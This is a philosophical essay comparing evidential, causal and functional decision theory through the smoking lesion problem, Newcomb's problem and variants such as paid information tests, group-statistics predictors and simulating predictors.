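An evidentialist who tells Susan to abstain in the reasoning version relies on her not knowing whether she has the lesion. Neal asks what she should do if, before deciding whether to smoke, she could pay a small sum for a test that reveals whether she has it. Once she has the result, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, whatever the result.

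Under CDT the fee is a waste of money, because Susan was going to smoke anyway. But Neal writes that EDT seems to recommend paying for the test and then smoking regardless of the result, which he finds "clearly irrational". He assumes that Susan doesn't value knowing about the lesion for its own sake, so she isn't paying for peace of mind.

People usually pay for information because they might act differently depending on the answer, but Susan would smoke whatever the result. The test would still change what she does, because without it she would follow EDT and abstain. She would in effect be paying for permission to enjoy something harmless.

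### Pollock's gene test

Neal adapts the argument from John Pollock's *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), which argues that thinking about how the predictor in Newcomb's problem works supports a form of CDT. In Pollock's story, as Neal retells it, you discover that the predictor relies on a gene. One variant goes with taking one box and the other with taking two, and the predictor has filled the opaque box accordingly. Before you choose, you can take a genetic test, which is free in one version and costs $500 in another. Pollock thinks it's uncontroversial that you should take both boxes whatever the result. He concludes that you should also take both if you don't know your variant, and that you shouldn't pay the $500.

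Neal adds that the offer must be a rare stroke of luck that comes after the prediction. If many people could take the test, the data behind the predictions would no longer be reliable. Susan's test must be rare too, because everyone who takes it smokes, and if everyone took it, no abstainers would be left to compare with the smokers.

The same argument can use a friend instead of a test. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, describes a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and would advise you to take both boxes no matter what she saw. In Susan's case, the friend could be a radiologist who has seen her scan. If Susan already knows that the radiologist would tell her to smoke, she has little need to hear the advice or pay for it.

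### Ahmed's reply

In a passage that Neal quotes from the 2014 book, Ahmed answers that a person faces "different problems" before and after getting the information. Beforehand, her act is a symptom of what is in the box, but afterwards it isn't. So it can be rational to take one box without the information and both boxes with it. A causalist may object that this change doesn't matter unless the person also learns something about what her act would cause. Ahmed replies that assuming this begs the question against EDT.

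This is a good reply to the claim that Susan should smoke now because she would smoke after either result. The student who skips studying could argue the same way, and an evidentialist rejects both arguments because the act is evidence about the state.

Ahmed's reply doesn't settle whether Susan should pay. It even suggests a reason for paying, since smoking would no longer be bad news once she had taken the test.

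### What the test is worth

Neal gives no figures for the test, but we can work them out for our example. Let c be the cost of the test, and let p be the probability that Susan is a carrier, given that she chooses to take it. She will smoke afterwards, which is worth 11 to a carrier and 91 to anyone else, so

V(test, then smoke) = 11p + 91(1 − p) − c = 91 − 80p − c

The answer depends on p, and so on what choosing the test would reveal about her:

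| | Abstain untested | Smoke untested | Test, then smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test says nothing about the lesion | 74 | 27 | 51 − c |
| Choosing the test is as good a sign as abstaining | 74 | 27 | 75 − c |
| Susan already knows that she reasons as non-carriers do | 74 | 75 | 75 − c |

If choosing the test is no evidence about whether Susan has the lesion, then under EDT she should refuse it, even if it is free, and abstain from smoking. If choosing it is as good a sign that she lacks the lesion as abstaining is, she should be willing to pay up to 1 unit for it. If she already knows that she reasons as non-carriers do, she can smoke without the test. Under CDT she should never pay, because the test is worth 51 − c to her and smoking untested is worth 51.

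Neal's charge therefore assumes that choosing the test is almost as good a sign as abstaining, and that Susan has not already had the good news. Under EDT, a free test is worth taking only if p is below 21.25 percent, and 20 percent of abstainers are carriers.

The assumption isn't unreasonable. Followers of CDT never pay for the test. If followers of EDT do, then everyone who pays follows EDT, only 20 percent of them are carriers, and by their own theory they are right to pay. If followers of EDT refuse instead, the few people who pay are curious or confused. If that has nothing to do with the lesion, half of them are carriers, and followers of EDT are right to refuse. So EDT supports paying if its followers pay and refusing if they refuse, but it doesn't settle which of these Susan should expect.

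A follower of EDT might even pay half a unit for a test that she would refuse if it were free. Followers of CDT have no objection to a free test. Suppose that just 11 of the 500 followers of CDT would accept one, along with all 500 followers of EDT. Slightly more than 21.25 percent of the people tested would then be carriers, which is enough for EDT to recommend refusing.

Under Jeffrey's amendment, which judges acts by the beliefs a person will have at the end of deliberation, EDT no longer recommends paying. If Susan were sure she was going to pay, and paying were a sign of following EDT, she would already think she probably didn't have the lesion. Smoking at once would then look better by c than paying first.

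The calculations for Pollock's test follow the same pattern. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box untested is worth $900,000. If the two variants are equally common and choosing the test is no evidence of which one you have, testing and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 less the fee, so EDT recommends refusing the test even if it is free. If choosing the test is as good a sign as taking one box, the figure is $901,000 less the fee, and EDT recommends paying the $500 fee.

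### Turning down free information

Refusing a free test may look worse than paying for one. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Let E stand for each answer you might learn. If you choose now, you must pick one act for all the answers. If you learn first, you can pick the best act for each:

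Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

The average of the best values, on the left, can't be lower than the best of the averages, on the right. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory, but notes that it requires the states of the world to be independent of the acts.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz works out the conditions a follower of EDT needs for the guarantee. One is that each answer must be as likely if she chooses to learn it as if she performs any of the acts without learning it. Susan's case can't meet this condition, because a positive result has a probability of 0.8 if she smokes untested and 0.2 if she abstains untested, and its probability if she takes the test can't equal both.

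So she may have reason to avoid the test, and even to pay to do so. Suppose a doctor is about to tell her the result, and the fact that she hears it is not itself evidence of whether she is a carrier. If paying the doctor to keep quiet and then abstaining is as good a sign as simply abstaining, then under EDT she should pay up to 74 − 51 = 23 units. Wells describes a more expensive example, Viewcomb, in which you can look inside Newcomb's opaque box for free or pay a fee not to look. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

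This is odd, but Wells points out that followers of EDT still end up richer in Viewcomb than followers of CDT, so he devised Newcomb Coin Toss, in which they end up poorer. As in his Coin Toss problem, a fair coin has settled what is in a box that you can buy for $3,000 or take for nothing. A predictor also turns a light on or off, depending on both the contents and your predicted choice. A follower of EDT who looks at the light will buy the box whether the light is on or off, because buying then brings slightly better news. Before looking, she regards buying as a $3,000 mistake, so she pays $2,000 not to look. If the predictor is perfect, she loses $1,000 on average, while a follower of CDT, who looks and takes the box for nothing, gains $1,000. The coin gave them both the same chances, so she can't blame her losses on bad luck.

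*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) reports Ahmed's reply to Wells that the comparison is unfair because the two people have different evidence from the start. Each knows which theory they will follow after looking. Weatherson responds that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one. If that difference makes the comparison unfair, it also undermines the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. This seems right, though it counts more against that argument than against EDT.

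### Is she just avoiding bad news?

Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but don't think paying to avoid information always supports it. In a case like Viewcomb, you pay because you now regard taking both boxes as the worse choice, and staying ignorant is the only way to commit your later self to taking one.

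Susan can't say quite the same. Suppose that people who take the test are equally likely to be carriers whether they smoke or abstain afterwards. Then even before the test, she agrees that if she takes it, she should smoke, by 51 to 50. She refuses the test because people who abstain untested are healthier than people who take it, rather than to protect herself from a bad decision later on.

This brings her closer to the prisoner in Isaacs and Levinstein's own example. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain he always makes the same choice when he sees red. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent confident that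 he will be tortured. If he does, he may have rigged the red light he is seeing, so it is weaker evidence and his confidence should be lower. EDT therefore recommends paying, although no later decision depends on it and the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this reasoning rests on a disputed view of evidence when you don't know which round you are in, and that a requirement like Jeffrey's would probably change the advice. But they distrust such requirements because these sometimes forbid every act.

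Isaacs and Levinstein explain that Ahmed distinguishes several senses of "ostrich-like". In the sense he prefers, an ostrich manipulates its beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, and an evidentialist can say that Susan isn't fooling herself either. Of the people who abstain untested, 26 percent get cancer, compared with half of those who take the test. She prefers to be in the healthier group, which was also her reason for abstaining.

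Evidentialists can also deny that free information is always worth having. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give an example with no lesion or predictor. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and at a glance you can tell where it points to within one place on either side. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53 and you glance at it, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you do better not to look.

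They replace Good's rule with a weaker one, that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Susan can obey this rule and still refuse the test. Imagine a machine that reads her scan, never shows it to her, and hands out cigarettes according to her instructions. She could tell it to hand out none whatever the scan shows, which amounts to abstaining, so she has no reason to avoid the machine. The test is different because she knows she wouldn't go on abstaining after it.

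Followers of CDT sometimes have to turn down free information too. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without further information. A stranger offers you a note about which box holds the money, and the note is 90 percent reliable. Under CDT, your expected payoff is $1 if you don't read the note and only 90 cents if you do.

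In the clock and note examples, though, the information leads people to choices that turn out worse. The test would instead lead Susan to smoke, which is 1 unit better for her whether or not she is a carrier. An evidentialist who has told her to abstain has accepted that loss, and can consistently tell her to refuse the free test. But the evidentialist must then advise her not to find out whether she is a carrier, even though either answer would persuade them both that she should smoke.

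## Does the same reply protect someone who takes both boxes?

A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with only $1,000 has a reply much like the sick smoker's. When one-boxers ask "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", Lewis replies for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The predictor had left the opaque box empty for nearly all of them before they chose. It had put the million in the box for people it expected to take one box, which two-boxers think is irrational, so Lewis says "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

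Gibbard and Harper had already drawn this moral in a passage that Lewis quotes. They wrote that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality "will be richly rewarded". Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded" because the money is in place before anyone chooses, so the choice can't have produced it.

### The two replies side by side

| | Sick smoker | Two-boxer with $1,000 |
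|---|---|---|
| The bad outcome | Cancer | An empty box |
| What settled it beforehand | The lesion | The prediction |
| Effect of the choice on it | None | None |
| What the other choice would have cost | 1 unit of pleasure | $1,000 |
| Why people who chose otherwise did better | Fewer of them have the lesion | The predictor expected them to take one box |

The figures follow the same pattern. Suppose that 500 people take one box and 500 take both, and that the predictor is right about 90 percent of each group. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But among people whose opaque box was full, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose opaque box was empty. One-boxers have the higher overall average only because 450 of them had a full box, compared with 50 of the two-boxers.

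Lewis also calls the winners irrational, which assumes that CDT is right. The smoker doesn't need a similar claim. In the desire version, she can explain her cancer without criticising anybody, since most healthy abstainers simply don't like cigarettes. A two-boxer could likewise say only that the million went to people whom the predictor expected to take one box. In the reasoning version, the smoker could go as far as Lewis, because by her standards good health goes mostly to people who reason badly.

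Lewis regretfully concludes that one-boxers needn't accept even the general moral that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagines a predictor who leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If taking one box were irrational by that standard, people who took one box could expect a million. EDT would then recommend taking one box, because doing so would be excellent news. The same happens if taking both boxes is the irrational choice. If the two choices were equally good, the predictor would never leave a million, and taking both would be better by $1,000. Every possibility therefore leads to a contradiction. A follower of EDT can never expect a choice to be both irrational and richly rewarded, and can consistently go on treating riches as a sign of rationality, which leaves what Lewis calls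 "a standoff".

The lesion defence leads to a similar standoff with anyone willing to say that Susan should abstain. Few people would say that, though many would take one box.

The proof is about choices, though, and the taunt is often aimed at theories. When the lesion was reversed so that it pushed people towards EDT, EDT's followers were much sicker than CDT's, even though everybody smoked. An evidentialist has to admit that people who follow the correct theory can predictably do worse than people who follow a mistaken one, at least when both groups make the same choices.

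### Is it fair to compare their winnings?

Ahmed and Price base the taunt on average winnings, and Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, explains why averages matter. Chloe, who took both boxes, protests that she could have been lucky and won $1,001,000. Erica answers that Chloe's poverty was predictable, because luck evens out if you play many times and your average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value. She adds that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, if the choice is the same each time.

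Ahmed and Price suppose that the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, so one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000. Neal points out that their argument should work equally well at 51 percent, where the averages are $510,000 and $491,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, although one-boxers would still average $600,000 to two-boxers' $401,000. Neal suspects that many people would take one box even then. But if Nozick was right about people, one-boxing appeals to them because the million is nearly certain, rather than because the average is better.

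Chloe answers that only the wealth a choice creates should count, so she denies that Erica deserves credit for her million, much as the smoker denies that her cancer is her fault. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, a two-boxer finds an average of $101,000 on the table and takes all of it, while a one-boxer finds an average of $901,000 and leaves $1,000 behind.

Erica suggests measuring each choice by how much it adds to a person's fortune, which would give her a million and Chloe a thousand. Chloe replies with a variant in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into your bank account the day before you choose, and you can't check the balance. If you then refuse the $1,000, your choice adds nothing to your fortune. Erica agrees that this is essentially the same game, and she would still refuse. She says that leaving the thousand behind is *evidence* that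 the million is there, and that this is enough for her to take credit for the million. Chloe can't see why. This is the same disagreement that divided people over Susan, about whether a choice gets credit for good news it didn't cause.

Chloe's position leaves her poorer than Erica in another of Gallow's games. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, so people who take X average $10 and people who take Y get $20. Under her final theory, Chloe should take X because it has the smaller expected loss. If she takes X, she should expect that Y would have paid $10 more, but if she took Y, she should expect that X would have paid $70 more. She takes X and says again that the world has punished her for being rational.

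This is much harder to accept than the two-boxer's version of the reply. Chloe expects she would have been richer with the other envelope, while a two-boxer knows taking one box would have left them $1,000 poorer. Smokers are in the two-boxer's position, since abstaining would have deprived them of a pleasure whether or not they had the lesion. Even if the reply fails for the envelopes, it could still succeed for cigarettes and boxes.

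### One prediction for everyone

Neal thinks that a prediction about *you* confuses people, so he invents an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem without one. The predictor studies a sample of some population, such as adults in Toronto, to find which choice is more common. It puts a million in everybody's opaque box if most people take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty if most take both.

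Suppose you know that 80 percent of the population make the same choice, but you have no idea which choice it is. You think the two possibilities are equally likely, and you consider yourself typical. If you take one box, the probability that most people do, and so that the million is there, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If you take both, it is 0.2. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000, much as in the ordinary problem.

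But nobody is in a position to make the taunt, because either everyone finds a million or nobody does. If everyone does, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. If nobody does, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Two-boxers are therefore richer by $1,000 in any actual population, even though they expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich. Neal explains that one-boxers are rich when most people take one box, two-boxers are poor when most people take both, and both groups treat their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

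An evidentialist can bring the taunt back by adding a second population. In a hypothetical pair of towns with 1,000 people each, 800 people take one box in the town where the boxes are full, and 200 do in the town where they are empty. Of the 1,000 one-boxers, 800 have full boxes, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal accepts that cooperators among his embezzlers could similarly do better on average if the rate of cooperation varied between groups and people were paired within their own group. He still thinks the embezzlers should refuse to cooperate, because nobody controls which group they belong to.

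The impersonal problem therefore doesn't refute the argument from averages, but it shows what the averages compare. One-boxers are richer on average only because more of them live in the rich town, just as abstainers were healthier on average because fewer of them had the lesion. Someone who attributes the smokers' poor health to the lesion should also attribute the two-boxers' poverty to the town.

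### Predicting from group statistics

Neal returns to individual predictions by letting the predictor sort people into groups, perhaps by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. The predictor bases each prediction on how often it has observed people in that group take one box. This method needs no technology beyond today's, though Neal admits that collecting the data would require money and a good deal of deception.

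In one of his examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which only 5 percent take one box. The other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor expects everyone in the smaller group to take one box, along with 13.9 percent of the larger group, whom it picks at random. This makes it right about 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. We can work out what they win:

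| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | Two-boxers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 | +$1,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | +$1,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 | −$539,000 |

This table has the same structure as the smoking table, but its units are dollars. The smaller group contains 73 percent of the one-boxers and only 11 percent of the two-boxers, and everyone in it gets the million whatever they choose. A two-boxer from the larger group who is asked why she isn't rich can answer that she is in that group through no fault of her own, and this explanation is as good as the smoker's.

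EDT recommends one box only if the chooser doesn't know too much about her group. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which the predictor asks a philosophy graduate student only whether she is one. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can tell that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both. In the tickle defence, Susan's craving likewise gives her evidence about the lesion before she chooses whether to smoke.

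In a realistic case she would know much less. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A two-boxer in this town does not know which of these differences matters. Even so, Neal thinks she should take both boxes now, because learning the whole causal story, whatever it was, would show her that she should.

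An evidentialist will reject this last step for the same reason they reject the student's argument for not studying. Neal suggests that people resist his conclusion because a lesion leaves only two possibilities to picture, while a realistic predictor leaves very many, and people who are uncertain tend to act as if their choice could influence what has already happened. He takes this last idea from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people in 1992 that a computer program had predicted their choice. 65 percent of them took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result shows that one-boxing is common but gives little evidence of why people do it.

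The table supports a more limited conclusion than Neal's. Anyone who thinks Susan should smoke because the lesion explains the difference in averages should take both boxes here. Someone who thinks she should smoke because she has already learned the bad news from her craving can consistently take one box, since people who don't know about their group haven't had any such news.

### A prediction can respond to how you decide

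Whether Susan has the lesion doesn't depend on how she makes decisions, but a predictor's prediction might. This difference is the best reason not to extend the analogy to every form of Newcomb's problem. It is also the basis of functional decision theory, according to which you should ask which output of your decision procedure would be best.

*Functional Decision Theory* gives the two problems the same stakes. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer $1,000,000, so any difference in the right answer must come from somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute it to the fact that a good predictor works by building an accurate model of the person. They compare the person and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and gets 7336, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Someone who follows functional decision theory therefore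 assumes that, rare errors aside, the predictor has foreseen whatever she chooses. She takes one box because the million is then probably there, whereas if she took both it would probably be missing. In the smoking problem, she can easily imagine smoking or abstaining with the same chance of cancer, so she smokes.

They support the distinction with a test. If a follower of CDT is offered a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, she will accept, because the commitment makes the million much more likely. If she is offered a binding commitment not to smoke before the cancer has spread, she will refuse, because it would deprive her of a pleasure and do nothing for her health. So CDT itself treats the two problems differently at this earlier stage.

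The test shows that the way she is disposed to choose can affect whether she gets the million, whereas no such disposition can affect the lesion. It doesn't show that she should take one box after the predictor has filled the boxes. A follower of CDT can accept an offer to commit early and still take both boxes without that offer, because once the boxes are filled, her choice has no effect on the money in them.

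That depends on the predictor. If the one that sorted people into two groups looked only at birthplace and height, a member of the larger group would still have a 13.9 percent chance of a million after binding herself to take one box. By the test in *Functional Decision Theory*, this predictor is like the lesion, so the theory should presumably recommend taking both boxes. But the predictor learned its percentages by watching other people, and some of them may have reasoned exactly as she does. If enough of them did, the output of that shared reasoning would affect the statistics, and she might have reason to take one box.

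Isaacs and Levinstein put the theory's position in causal terms by saying that when a predictor models you, its prediction is downstream of your decision procedure but upstream of your reaching for the boxes. The theory otherwise works like CDT, so it can recommend one box without treating the choice as good news. Lewis's complaint about "managing the news" therefore doesn't apply to everyone who takes one box. Isaacs and Levinstein add that causalists can still object to the theory's broader notion of influence, which isn't causal influence in the ordinary sense.

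Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the claim that the riches were reserved for the irrational. They agree that it would be unfair to reward people for the procedure they use. A predictor could pay only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, for example, and their success wouldn't show that they chose rationally. But Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted *act*, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, however they decide to do so. They say that calling the winners irrational assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

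Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the word "irrational" adds nothing to the two-boxer's defence. The distinction between acts and procedures also matters for the reasoning version. With a rule lesion, good health is correlated with a person's decision rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider that kind of advantage uninformative. By their standard, the sick smoker has a better answer than the two-boxer.

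### How much response is enough?

Sjölander's measure compares theories by how well people would do if everyone had to follow the same one. In the smoking lesion problem it favoured CDT, because changing people's theories changed nobody's health. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends heavily on how the predictor responds to such a change. Sjölander allows a person's theory to affect the prediction directly, since a predictor might observe eye movements, body language or neural activity, all of which could change if the person reasoned differently.

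Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows CDT, everyone takes both boxes, and if everyone follows EDT, everyone takes only one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Write p(CDT) and p(EDT) for the chance of an empty box under each policy. The averages are then

CDT: x + z × (1 − p(CDT))

EDT: z × (1 − p(EDT))

CDT does better only if

p(CDT) − p(EDT) < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, so EDT does better if enforcing CDT would leave more than one extra box in every thousand empty. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and a new policy changes none of them, the difference on the left is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If the predictor stays 90 percent accurate under either policy, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and EDT does better by $799,000.

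This threshold is very low, and most people who picture a nearly infallible predictor probably imagine one that would pass it. But a policy-maker who follows CDT would agree with the calculation. She would enforce EDT before the predictions were made, because doing so would cause more boxes to be full. The result therefore shows which theory is better to have at the time of the prediction, but it doesn't settle what to do in front of a box that someone has already filled or left empty.

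### When the predictor simulates your thoughts

Neal accepts that taking one box is right if the predictor simulates your thoughts in detail. He thinks a predictor would have to do this to be 99.99 percent accurate. He doubts that statistics about groups could make a predictor nearly perfect, since a person's decision may depend on whether an old memory comes back or a pencil breaks during a calculation. On the view of consciousness that he assumes, the simulation would be conscious and its thoughts would feel just like yours, so you can't tell while you deliberate whether you are the person or the simulation.

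If you are the person, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. With an equal chance of being either, the advantage of one box under CDT is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

so CDT and EDT both recommend it. The calculation assumes that a simulation would care what happens to the real person, which Neal thinks is natural for someone who has the same thoughts and can't be sure of not being that person. A simulation that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain either way, and CDT would again recommend taking both.

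By the same calculation, one box is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. The two-boxer's reply, "We never were given any choice about whether to have a million", fails here because it is false of the simulation, whose choice decided whether the million would be there.

Neal concedes less here than he may appear to. He still chooses by causal effects, and one box wins because the choice might cause the box to be full. He also notes that one could refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, since you can't be sure you are choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes. He doesn't treat the person and the simulation as one chooser who must always do the same thing. If the predictor ran three simulations and followed the majority, and all of them could randomise independently, you would do best to take both boxes about one time in 6,000, for an expected gain of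 eight cents.

Neal and the functional decision theorists would still disagree about an accurate simulation that wasn't conscious. Neal says you would then know you weren't the simulation. He would treat the prediction like one based on group statistics, so he would have you take both boxes. Functional decision theorists would have you take one, because they care only that the simulation reaches the same decision as you.

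### How close does the reasoning version come?

The reasoning version brings smoking closer to Newcomb's problem in two ways. First, everyone in Newcomb's problem wants money and has the same information, so differences in choice have to come from how people reason. The same is true with a rule lesion, but not with a lesion that produces a craving. Second, the reasoning version removes the craving, which an evidentialist could otherwise cite as a reason to smoke but take one box.

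The remaining difference is the direction of causation. In the reasoning version, the lesion affects how Susan reasons, but when a predictor responds to its subject, the subject's reasoning affects the prediction. Susan would have had the same lesion even if she had followed EDT all her life, whereas a two-boxer who had done so would probably have found a million in the box.

Someone who takes both boxes is in Susan's position if the predictor uses only fixed facts about people, such as their birthplace. Birthplace may influence how someone reasons, but not the other way round. The lesion defence therefore protects this two-boxer as well as it protects Susan, and the closest parallel is the reasoning version of her case.

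A two-boxer who faces a responsive predictor can use only half of the reply. She can still say that the box was already empty when she chose and that leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't have filled it, but not that it was empty for reasons unconnected with how she decides. She is like the smoker in Greene's example, who got the lesion by following CDT. Elga lists an answer that causalists can give about Professor Causey's outlets, which shock people who are going to touch them. They can agree that Causey would be better off becoming the sort of person who leaves outlets alone, and still maintain that touching one is right for the person he is now. A two-boxer can likewise wish she had been a one-boxer when the predictor examined her, and still take both boxes.
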